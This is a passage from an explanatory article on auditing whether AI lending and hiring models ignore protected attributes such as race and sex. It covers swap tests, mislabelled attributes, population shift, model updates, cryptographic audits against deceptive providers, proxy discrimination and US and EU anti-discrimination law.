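If an auditor changes the names on enough randomly chosen applications and no answer changes, the auditor can put an upper confidence bound on how often those names change the tested output under the tested prompt, but this doesn't establish that the model ignores race.

The certificate is weaker if the model doesn't connect the signal with the group. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the intended group in 504 of their versions. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for the Native American ones and 8% for the White ones. Otherwise, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. A test that compares two groups the model can't distinguish would find no effect, even if the model treats them differently when the group is clear.

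The rest of the text may also reveal the attribute. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés without names. The résumés listed identical language skills and differed only in a passage about community work, activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic background in 75.7% of cases. If an auditor changes only the name on a résumé with such a passage, the two signals conflict, and the model may rely on the passage.

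However, a model can identify a group without using that information. Chen and Xiao put any common effect of ethnicity on the models' suitability scores at less than 0.13 points out of 100.

When a model takes a table of inputs, the easiest way to prove that it doesn't use A is to show that A is not among them. Deleting names from a text doesn't prove this. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender was still strongly recoverable from German résumés written by language models after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, while ethnicity was only weakly recoverable. A certificate for a language model should therefore list the words the auditor changed, the prompt, the outputs compared and how often those outputs change on reruns.

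### Guessed attributes

Many lenders don't record sex or race, so auditors guess them from names or addresses, as Coots and colleagues had to. Wrong guesses make the model's use of the attribute look smaller.

Suppose a profile has equal numbers of women and men, the model scores women 0.06 lower, and the guessed sex is wrong for 10% of each sex. The people labelled as women are 90% women, and the people labelled as men are 10% women, so the average scores of the two labelled groups differ by 0.048, which is 80% of the true difference. The gap depends on the square of the difference, so the estimated gap falls from 0.0009 to about 0.0006. An error rate of e multiplies the estimated gap in such a profile by (1 − 2e)², so a 20% error rate reduces it to 36% of its true value.

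Wrong guesses about gender shrink the estimated gap more in profiles with few women. If 2% of the people in a profile are women and the guess is wrong 10% of the time, about 85% of the people labelled as women are men. The estimated gap is then only about an eighth of the true one.

For a fixed model and a complete file, wrong labels cannot make the true gap look larger. Once A and Z are known, the score is fixed, so wrong labels only mix women's scores with men's. If the file leaves out an input, wrong labels can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model ignores sex but lowers the scores of recent immigrants, whose short credit histories are missing from the auditor's file. If the guessing tool tends to label unfamiliar foreign names as female, the people labelled as women will have lower scores.

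For balanced profiles and a complete file, an auditor can correct an upper bound by dividing it by (1 − 2e)², but this requires a reliable estimate of the error rate e. In the example with 20% errors, an auditor who assumed 10% would correct 0.0003 to only 0.0005, well below the true 0.0009. The auditor should therefore use the highest plausible error rate and state its source in the certificate.

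Two of the earlier methods avoid the problem. An attribute-blind predictor bounds the gap without using A, so wrong labels can't affect it, though it shouldn't use first names because it could reconstruct sex from them. An attribute-swap test runs the model with both values, so the auditor doesn't need to know the applicant's actual sex. Guessed attributes are mainly a problem for auditors who estimate the gap directly from logs.

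Sometimes the errors are deliberate. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, propose that a platform protect its users' privacy by releasing an altered dataset for the audit. In one version, the platform randomly changes some values in every column with a probability known to the auditor, who can then correct the approval rates for each group. But the decisions and the other inputs are also altered, so two people with the same recorded Z may have had different true inputs. Another version releases synthetic records that preserve the relationships between the attribute, the outcome and the decision, plus only 12 other randomly chosen relationships between pairs of columns. Both versions suit a comparison of approval rates better than a test of non-use, which needs the model's answers to exact pairs.

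### A different population

A swap rate describes the population that the test cases came from. If the lender later serves a different population, the swap rate may change even though the model doesn't.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the error in a fairness metric can grow in proportion to the distance between the two populations. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. For example, if 7% of one population and 2% of the other are over 75, the distance is at least 0.05.

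The proof uses a model that decides by the protected attribute alone for applicants with a special mark, and by a random number in the applicant's record, unrelated to the protected attribute, for everyone else. In one population nobody has the mark, and in the other a share α does. The populations are otherwise the same, so the distance between them is α. The difference in approval rates between the two groups defined by the protected attribute is 0 in the first population and α in the second.

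For this model, the swap rate is also 0 in one population and α in the other, because changing the protected attribute changes the decision for everyone with the mark and nobody else. For any model, the swap rates in the two populations differ by at most α, because "a swap would change this applicant's decision" is an event, and no event's probability differs by more than α between them. The swap rate among deployed cases is therefore at most the audited upper bound plus α.

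A difference between the audited and deployed populations can greatly weaken a certificate. After 3,000 swaps of the protected attribute without a flip in the model's output, the upper bound on the flip rate is 0.1%. If the deployed population is at a distance of 5% from the audited one, the bound rises to 5.1%.

The bound is much tighter if we assume instead that no kind of applicant is more than three times as common in the deployed population as in the audited one. The swap rate then can't be more than three times as high, so the bound rises only to 0.3%. But the assumption fails if the lender starts to serve a kind of applicant who never appeared in the audit. With many inputs, both the distance and the ratio are hard to estimate, so it is usually better to draw fresh cases from current applicants. The certificate should give the population and the dates from which the auditor drew the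 cases.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also trained a model on Californian data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then measured the difference between its rates for women and men using people from other states. The difference in California was 0.01, but the estimates from other states were wrong by about 0.13 on average. Using data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, would have led an auditor to the wrong conclusion.

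Errors this large are less likely for a swap rate, because it changes only if the new population has more or fewer people for whom the model uses sex. The difference between women's and men's rates changes whenever their jobs or working hours differ between states, even if the model ignores sex.

Swap rates can still vary a lot with the test material, because a test set with few borderline cases will generally produce few flips. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives counts for GLM-5.1 that imply a swap rate of 5.9%. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports an overall rate of 1.1% for the related model GLM-5, using 3,000 short decision scenarios in ten fields. The models and the changed features also differ, so the test material explains at most part of the gap.

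### Updates after the audit

If a lender refits its model after the audit, the certificate covers a function that the lender no longer uses. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* proposes a way to approve updates in advance. The lender tells the auditor which family of models the next version will come from, such as random forests. The auditor uses labelled cases from the current model to estimate its statistical parity, the difference in approval rates between two groups. The auditor then identifies the models in the new family with nearly the same value, and the lender may switch to any of them.

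The number of cases the auditor needs depends on how many different group disparities the new family can produce. For example, there are eight ways to approve or reject two women and one man, but these give only five different values for the difference in approval rates. The paper uses counts like these to define the SP dimension. To find one suitable model with an error of at most ε, an auditor needs a sample roughly proportional to the SP dimension divided by ε².

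The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how much data it takes to learn a model from the family. So auditing parity takes no more information than learning the model. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough to learn the model.

In the paper's experiments, a neural network or a random forest replaced a logistic regression. With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the estimated parity, the difference between approval rates, was about 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 percentage points on data about students' performance.

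These results don't transfer to non-use, because an update can preserve parity and still introduce direct use. Non-use is safe under a much simpler kind of update, where the new version takes only Z as its input. The auditor can check this in the code.

For any other update, the auditor should repeat the swap test on fresh cases. The old cases are unsuitable if the developer could have seen them, because a model chosen with knowledge of them may do better on them than on other people. Repeated tests also need a stricter standard, as separate tests of many groups do. If a lender releases 12 versions a year and the auditor divides the permitted 5% error equally among them, each version needs about 5,480 swaps without a flip to meet a tolerance of 0.1%, compared with 2,995 for a single audit.

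The certificate should identify the exact model version it covers and expire when the model changes. This is harder when a lender rents a language model from another company, because that company may update it without the lender's involvement.

### Tying the audit to the deployed model

A provider can also mislead an audit, so a certificate should state what connects the audited answers to the real decisions.

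#### Audits with hidden queries

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the provider can't tell which of its answers the auditor reads. The two sides agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which lets the auditor detect any later changes. The auditor then reads the answers for a random subset through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones. The auditor learns only the answers in that subset, which helps to protect the provider's trade secrets.

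To pass reliably, a dishonest provider would have to give false answers throughout the candidate set. The auditor can detect these false answers with verification cases, for which it already knows the deployed model's answer. In simulations with 50 verification cases, the chance of detection rose from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90% for race in the COMPAS data, and from 20% to 36% for gender in data on credit card defaults. In a dataset of social media posts with one very small group, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

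The extra work is modest. In these experiments, the provider had to label twice as many cases as the auditor read. Retrieving an answer took about a thousandth of a second from a small database and about a tenth of a second from a one-gigabyte database.

Hidden queries would probably help less with a swap test. In these simulations, a provider could pass the ordinary audit by hiding half of the difference between groups, but with hidden queries it had to hide essentially all of it. A swap test that allows no flips already requires the provider to hide every flip, so adding hidden queries would barely change the share of its answers that are false. The chance of detecting false answers with a given number of verification cases depends on that share.

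Godinot and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the candidate set. If that set doesn't represent the provider's real users, good behaviour on it may not extend to them.

#### Interactive proofs

An auditor may also want to leave most of the work to the model's owner without having to trust the owner's results. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies protocols for this. Its results cover any rate that an auditor can compute case by case, including how often a prediction changes when someone alters the input, so they apply to swap rates.

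Suppose the owner claims a rate of 7%, and the auditor wants to detect an error of one percentage point. In the simplest protocol, the auditor picks a sample on the order of 10,000 cases, and the owner reports the result for each. The auditor checks that the average matches the claim and recomputes a random subset of the results. If the true rate in the sample is a percentage point away from the reported one, at least 1% of the reported results must be false. Recomputing 300 results would miss every false one only about 5% of the time. Detecting an error of g requires the owner to evaluate on the order of 1/g² cases and the auditor on the order of 1/g.

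With data on real people, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² fresh cases, even though it evaluates few of them. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this when the rate isn't close to 0 or 1. If the cases come from a public generator of synthetic data, the auditor needs only about 1/g of them. A public random number drawn after the model is fixed, such as a lottery result, can determine the test cases, so the owner evaluates the model once and any number of auditors can check the result. But this certificate describes synthetic people. It extends to real applicants only if the two populations are close, which the protocol doesn't check.

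These proofs would save little work for an auditor who expects no flips, since an ordinary swap test with a tolerance of 1% needs only about 300 cases, all without flips. They are more useful for rates well above zero, such as differences in approval rates or the 7.4% rate for GPT-5.4-mini.

Couteau and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed, so their guarantee doesn't cover an owner who changes it after learning the test cases. Other cryptographic methods can prove that a provider computed its answers with a particular model, without revealing the model. Godinot and colleagues note that these methods offer strong guarantees but usually need the provider's active cooperation and may require a lot of computation.

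#### Comparing real decisions

A simpler check is to collect a random sample of real decisions after the audit, preferably from the applicants themselves, and run the same applications through the audited model. If 3,000 sampled decisions all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of real decisions differ from the audited model's. This works only if the audited model is deterministic and the auditor has every input it used.

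The auditor doesn't have to test swapped applications on the live system. Suppose the audited model also had no flips in 3,000 swaps. Then, with at least 90% confidence, for all but at most 0.2% of applicants, the live system gave the same decision the audited model would have given, and the audited model's decision would not have changed if their recorded sex had been different. The confidence is lower than 95% because either of the two bounds could be wrong.

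## Would certified non-use show that the model does not discriminate?

Certifying that a model does not use a protected attribute rules out one kind of discrimination, where the model treats two otherwise identical applicants differently because of that attribute. A certified model can still approve one group far less often than another.

Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people apply to a lender. They live in two postcodes, North and South, with 80% of the White applicants in North and 80% of the Black applicants in South. In each postcode, half of the applicants from each group have high incomes. The model's only inputs are income and postcode. It approves everyone with a high income, and people with low incomes only if they live in North.

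Race isn't an input, so changing it can't change a decision, and the gap for race given income and postcode is zero. Both groups live in both postcodes, so the zero doesn't come from a lack of overlap. Yet the model approves 900 of the 1,000 White applicants and 600 of the 1,000 Black applicants. It rejects the low-income residents of South, of whom 100 are White and 400 are Black.

### How dropping an attribute moves its weight

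Nobody has to choose a postcode rule on purpose. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show how ordinary model fitting can produce one. In their example, loan clerks set interest rates by the formula

rate = base − s − a

where s is the applicant's relative salary and a stands for race, positive for White applicants and negative for others. The clerks ignore the postcode p, which is positive for wealthy areas. A linear model fitted to their decisions with all three inputs recovers this formula. But if the developer deletes race before fitting, the model becomes

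rate = base − s − r p

where r is the correlation between race and postcode. (This simple form requires race and postcode to have a variance of 1 and salary to be unrelated to both.) The fit still tries to explain the clerks' discrimination, and the best linear guess at a from p is r p.

Suppose a is 1 for White applicants and −1 for others, in equal numbers, and r is 0.6. The clerks charged White applicants two percentage points less than others with the same salary. Under the new model the average difference is 0.72 points, because the coefficient on postcode is 0.6 and the groups' average postcode values differ by 1.2. In general, the new model keeps a fraction r² of the original difference. It also charges White applicants in poor areas more than White applicants in rich ones, which the clerks never did.

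*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* reports a simulation with the same arithmetic. The output was twice an input whose correlation with the protected attribute was 0.5. The formula didn't contain the attribute, but the attribute alone accounted for 25% of the output's variance. The paper also examines a classifier trained on the Adult income data. Sex influenced the classifier's predictions partly through other inputs, so the paper concludes that deleting the sex column would not make the classifier fair.

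Grabowicz and colleagues propose removing the influence of race while preserving the influence of every other input. One way is to fit the model with race included and then average its predictions over the values of race, using the same weights for every applicant. In the example, this gives base − s, with no weight on the postcode. The deployed model doesn't take race as an input, so it would pass an audit for non-use, but the developer needed race to build it.

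### Finding a proxy

Datta and colleagues count part of a model as a proxy only if it is associated with the protected attribute and influences the output. A postcode that reveals race is not a proxy if the model gives it no weight, nor is an influential input such as salary if it carries no information about race.

An auditor can check both conditions exactly in a linear regression. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) define a component of the model as a sum of its terms, each multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1. They measure association by the squared correlation between the component and the attribute, and influence by the component's variance relative to the output's. The auditor sets a threshold for each measure and looks for a component that exceeds both. There are infinitely many components, but the auditor can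 search them by solving a second-order cone program, a standard type of optimisation problem that software solves efficiently.

In the interest-rate model with r = 0.6, the postcode term has a squared correlation of 0.36 with race and accounts for about 26% of the variance in predicted rates. The squared correlation between race and the predicted rate is only about 0.10, so an auditor who looked only at the predicted rates would see a much weaker link.

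The auditor has to search combinations of inputs because two together can reveal what neither reveals alone. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues describe an employer with two test scores in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*. The aptitude score equals the candidate's ability, which is unrelated to sex. The coding score equals ability plus one point for candidates of one sex. If the employer hires on the coding score minus the aptitude score, ability cancels and the decision depends only on sex. The model has no sex column, and the aptitude score alone carries no information about sex, so deleting inputs that individually predict sex would not reliably find the problem.

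The thresholds, like the tolerance for a swap rate, are a matter of judgement. Even a component that clearly exceeds them may have a legitimate purpose, so Yeom and colleagues extend their method to inputs that the auditor accepts as a business necessity.

### What the auditor holds fixed

The postcode lender can pass or fail depending on which inputs the auditor holds fixed when comparing the two groups. With the figures above, the gap for race in the lender's decisions takes these values:

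| Held fixed | Difference in approval rates, White minus Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 points | 0.0225 |
| Income | 0 at high incomes, 60 points at low incomes | 0.045 |
| Postcode | 0 in both postcodes | 0 |
| Income and postcode | 0 everywhere | 0 |

An audit that compares groups' approval rates without holding any inputs fixed tests **demographic parity**, which requires the rates to be equal. If it holds every input fixed, it tests non-use, provided the groups overlap and the file is complete. If it holds fixed only the inputs that the auditor considers legitimate, it tests **conditional parity**. Here, adding income to the fixed inputs doubles the gap and adding postcode removes it, so the verdict depends on whether the auditor considers postcode legitimate.

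That decision depends on the purpose of the loan or the job, and it cannot be settled with a statistic. Grabowicz and colleagues give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, where women's overall admission rate was lower than men's because women applied to more competitive departments. Investigators treated the choice of department as a legitimate explanation and judged the process lawful. Banks' history of redlining, or refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, is a reason to be much more reluctant to accept postcode as a legitimate explanation in lending.

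**Equalised odds** holds the outcome fixed instead. In lending, for example, each group must have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would not. Dutta and colleagues point out that if the recorded outcomes, such as past hiring scores, are themselves the product of discrimination, a model that perfectly copies them satisfies equalised odds.

#### Two ways of matching criteria to zeros

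*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* matches fairness criteria to sensitivity indices, and Raskutti and colleagues match them to types of null importance. In both accounts, a criterion holds when the corresponding quantity is zero.

| Criterion | *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* | Raskutti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Variance of the groups' average outputs | Dependence between output and A |
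| Equalised odds | The same variance among people with the same outcome | The same dependence once the outcome is known |
| No disparate treatment | Average variance of the output given all other inputs | No entry |
| Equal average errors | Variance of the groups' average losses | No entry |
| Proxy fairness | No entry | Dependence between one input and A, given the other inputs |
| Individual fairness | No entry | Slope of the output in A near a given case |
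| Counterfactual fairness | Indices for direct and indirect causal paths | Change in the output's distribution when everyone's A is set to another value |

The two accounts of demographic parity are equivalent for yes-or-no decisions but can differ for scores. Suppose every White applicant scores 0.6, while half the Black applicants score 0.4 and half score 0.8. Both groups average 0.6, so the sensitivity index is zero, but with a cut-off of 0.7 the lender would approve half the Black applicants and none of the White ones.

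The entry for disparate treatment is the mMSE gap on the model's output, which is the closest of these measures to non-use. But the paper calls this index by the name of a different one, which also counts influence through correlated inputs. In the simulation where the output was twice a correlated input, the index matching the formula is 0 and the index matching the name is 0.25. An auditor should therefore specify the formula rather than rely on the name. The fairness table in Raskutti and colleagues has no row for disparate treatment, although their global functional null would fit there.

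Unlike proxy use, their version of proxy fairness doesn't involve the model. An input fails if it adds information about race beyond what the other inputs provide, even if the model never uses it. Duplicate inputs can pass because neither adds anything to the other. For example, if a file contains both the postcode and an area code that always matches it, both pass.

For counterfactual fairness, Raskutti and colleagues compare whole distributions of outputs, whereas Dutta and colleagues ask whether the same person's output would change. Consider the earlier lender that approves women with an account and men without one. It would approve the half of applicants with an account if everyone were a woman, and the other half if everyone were a man. The two distributions are identical, although every decision flips. Unlike a swap test, both versions of counterfactual fairness let the attribute change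 other inputs, such as Clara's number of publications in the tenure example.

Non-use has one advantage over demographic parity when an auditor cares about several attributes. If a model ignores sex for every combination of the other inputs, and also ignores race for every combination, it must ignore the two together. Demographic parity for each attribute does not guarantee parity for their combinations. For example, a lender that approved only White women and Black men could have equal approval rates by sex and by race, yet reject every Black woman and every White man. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* makes the same point with a product of two attributes.

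### Why the records can't separate fair from unfair use

Dutta and colleagues try to measure only the part of a disparity that legitimate inputs don't explain. They call an input "critical" if the job requires it, as a coding test might be for a software engineer, and they call disparity that critical inputs can't account for "non-exempt". They want a measure of it to have six properties:

- It is zero if the attribute has no causal influence on the output.
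- It is positive if the output carries information about the attribute that the critical inputs don't contain.
- It detects discrimination that opposite effects hide, but is zero when the influence passes only through critical inputs in a specified way.
- It equals the total disparity if no input is critical.
- It never rises when another input becomes critical.
- It is zero if every input is critical.

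They prove that no observational measure has all six. An observational measure is one that an analyst can compute from the distribution of the recorded data without knowing what caused what.

Their proof compares two cases, which we can describe as two employers. Both give candidates a coding test, and both hire the men who pass and the women who fail. Half the candidates are women, and half of each sex are capable. The first employer's test is faulty and reverses women's results, so capable women fail and incapable women pass. Because this employer hires the women who fail, it hires the capable candidates of both sexes. The second employer's test is accurate, so it hires capable men and incapable women.

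Each combination of sex, test result and decision occurs equally often in both employers' data, so any observational measure must give both employers the same value. But the first property requires a value of zero for the first employer, because sex has no effect on who gets the job once its effects through the test are included. The third property requires a positive value for the second employer.

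Access to the model wouldn't help either, because both employers use the same formula. Changing the recorded sex while holding the test result fixed flips every decision at both, so both fail an audit for non-use, even though one hires on ability alone. To tell them apart, an auditor has to find out how the test works.

Conditional parity can raise a false alarm even when the formula ignores sex. In another example from Dutta and colleagues, ability is 0 or 1 and the coding test adds a point for one sex, but the employer ignores the test and hires on code samples that reveal ability. Among candidates who score 1 on the test, those who received the extra point have ability 0 and the others have ability 1. Conditional parity fails because the employer hires nobody in that group from the sex that received the extra point and everybody from the other.

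**Unique information**, an observational alternative, counts only the information about the attribute that is in the output but not in the critical inputs. It avoids this false alarm, but it misses the second employer, whose overall hiring rates are equal. Dutta and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on non-exempt disparity, so a zero doesn't rule out such disparity. Their own measure has all six properties, but an auditor can compute it only with the correct causal model of how sex affects the inputs.

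### What anti-discrimination law requires

Lawmakers don't all ask for the same zero. Some rules concern the reason for a decision, and others concern its effects on a group.

#### The United States

US law distinguishes **disparate treatment**, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from **disparate impact**, applying a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer used aptitude tests unrelated to the job, and in housing in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against lending discrimination, allows them.

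For almost fifty years Regulation B, which implements that act, recognised an "effects test" for lenders. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test, effective 21 July 2026, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports. The bureau argues that the act does not mention effects, and that liability for effects may push lenders to take race or sex into account to protect themselves. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that allowed courts to consider the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Many opponents also told the bureau that the effects test matters more now that lenders use AI. The proposal drew roughly 64,500 comments, mostly from individuals, and a majority opposed it.

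Certified non-use is fairly good evidence of compliance with the remaining rule. The commentary to Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, within limits, but no other prohibited basis as a variable. Proof from the code that sex isn't an input would show that the model meets this requirement for sex. An upper bound on the swap rate is weaker evidence, since the regulation doesn't allow even slight use of sex.

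Neither would settle the question of proxies. The CFPB still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristics. The postcode lender broke the law if it chose its rule to exclude Black applicants but, on the bureau's reading, not if it chose the rule because low-income borrowers in South default more often. The formula is the same in both cases, so the auditor would need evidence of intent, such as internal messages or records of how the lender selected its inputs.

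Other agencies have moved in the same direction. A presidential order of April 2025 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But an agency's decision not to enforce doesn't overturn the Supreme Court's rulings. If the postcode lender offers mortgages, rejected applicants can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, and a certificate of non-use would not be a defence. The same is true of employers under *Griggs*.

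The law on lending could also change again. The suit that Rouzer reported is before a federal court in Massachusetts, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second challenge to the rule. NCLC reports that the plaintiffs in the other suit, in the District of Columbia, are asking the court to vacate the rule.

#### The European Union

EU directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. **Direct discrimination** is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. **Indirect discrimination** occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

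Certified non-use is good evidence against direct discrimination, but not conclusive. The EU's Court of Justice treats refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, so a model that penalised pregnancy could directly discriminate by sex even without a sex column. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons relating to the residents' ethnic origin, even though the company treated everyone in the district alike.

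The certificate is no defence against a claim of indirect discrimination. The postcode lender would have to justify the postcode rule by showing, for example, that it predicts default and that no less harmful rule would do as well.

Insurance law comes closer to requiring only non-use. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court struck down an exemption that had let insurers set different premiums for women and men. The European Commission's guidance on the ruling still allows insurers to use genuine risk factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size in car insurance. A certificate of non-use would settle much of the question, but the insurer would still have to show that the correlated factors predict risk in their own right.

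#### Tests written into the rules

New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the postcode rule were used for jobs instead of loans, this ratio would be 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67.

The audit covers sex, race and their combinations, but the city sets no minimum ratio. Certified non-use can't replace the audit, because a tool that ignores race can still have a low ratio, as in this case. A ratio of 1 doesn't show non-use either, because opposite effects can cancel out.

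Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of external data and algorithms also concerns outcomes. It defines unfair discrimination to include using data that correlate with race or another protected class and produce a disproportionately negative outcome, beyond what the underlying insurance risk reasonably explains. In 2023, the state's insurance division circulated a draft rule for life insurers that proposed a statistical test. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates after controlling for a short list of factors, including age and tobacco use. If the difference was statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate which variables caused it.

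This is a test of conditional parity with the legitimate inputs chosen in advance, so certified non-use wouldn't satisfy it. The draft also requires the difference to be statistically significant, so an insurer with few applicants could avoid the investigation even if the difference is large.

### Should a model ignore the attribute at all?

All of this assumes that ignoring a protected attribute is desirable, which is itself in dispute.

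The main argument for blindness is that people are entitled to a decision that doesn't depend on their race or sex. If a lender subtracts points from every man because men default more often on average, a careful man loses points because other men default. People who lose out when a disadvantaged group gets extra points can raise the same objection. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because the highest scorers were mostly White. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated by race, since it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

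Blindness is also comparatively easy to check, because the auditor doesn't have to decide which inputs are legitimate or how much inequality is acceptable.

Critics reply that a blind model can make less accurate predictions. Among the hundred borrowers with identical finances, 92% of the women repaid and 88% of the men. If those rates hold in the wider population, a lender that prices loans by risk and predicts a 90% chance of repayment for everyone overcharges the women and undercharges the men. Lipton and colleagues' hiring example shows another drawback, since the algorithm that had to equalise hiring rates without using sex ended up rewarding long hair.

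The case against ignoring a protected attribute is strongest when the other inputs are biased. Dutta and colleagues imagine an interview score that equals ability plus an undeserved bonus for one group. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, half of each group has ability 0 and half has ability 1, and interviewers give every man an extra point. An employer who knows each candidate's sex can subtract the point to recover ability. An employer who doesn't know can't tell a capable woman from an incapable man, since both score 1. The best prediction of ability is then half the score, which makes men's predicted ability 0.5 higher on average, although the sexes are equally able.

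Averaging over the attribute, which worked for the biased loan clerks, makes things worse here. The model fitted with sex subtracts one point from men and none from women. If half the candidates are men, the averaged version subtracts half a point from everyone, so men stay a full point ahead. The method removes bias in the training decisions but not in the inputs. Grabowicz and colleagues recognise this and suggest first removing the attribute's influence from the affected input. But for the interview score, that means using each candidate's sex when making the decision, so the whole procedure would fail a swap test.

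A similar disagreement concerns special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for people who would otherwise not get credit. The CFPB's 2026 rule forbids for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The organisations suing the bureau regard the programmes as an important way to overcome past and present discrimination.

Defenders of blindness can reasonably reply to the interview example that the correction is only as accurate as the employer's knowledge of the bias. An employer that subtracted two points from men instead of one would be discriminating against them while claiming to be fair. As the example of the two employers with the coding test showed, we can't tell from the records or the formula whether a correction is justified. An employer that wants an exception should therefore have to provide separate evidence of the bias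 and its size, for example by having new assessors mark interview transcripts without knowing the candidates' sex.
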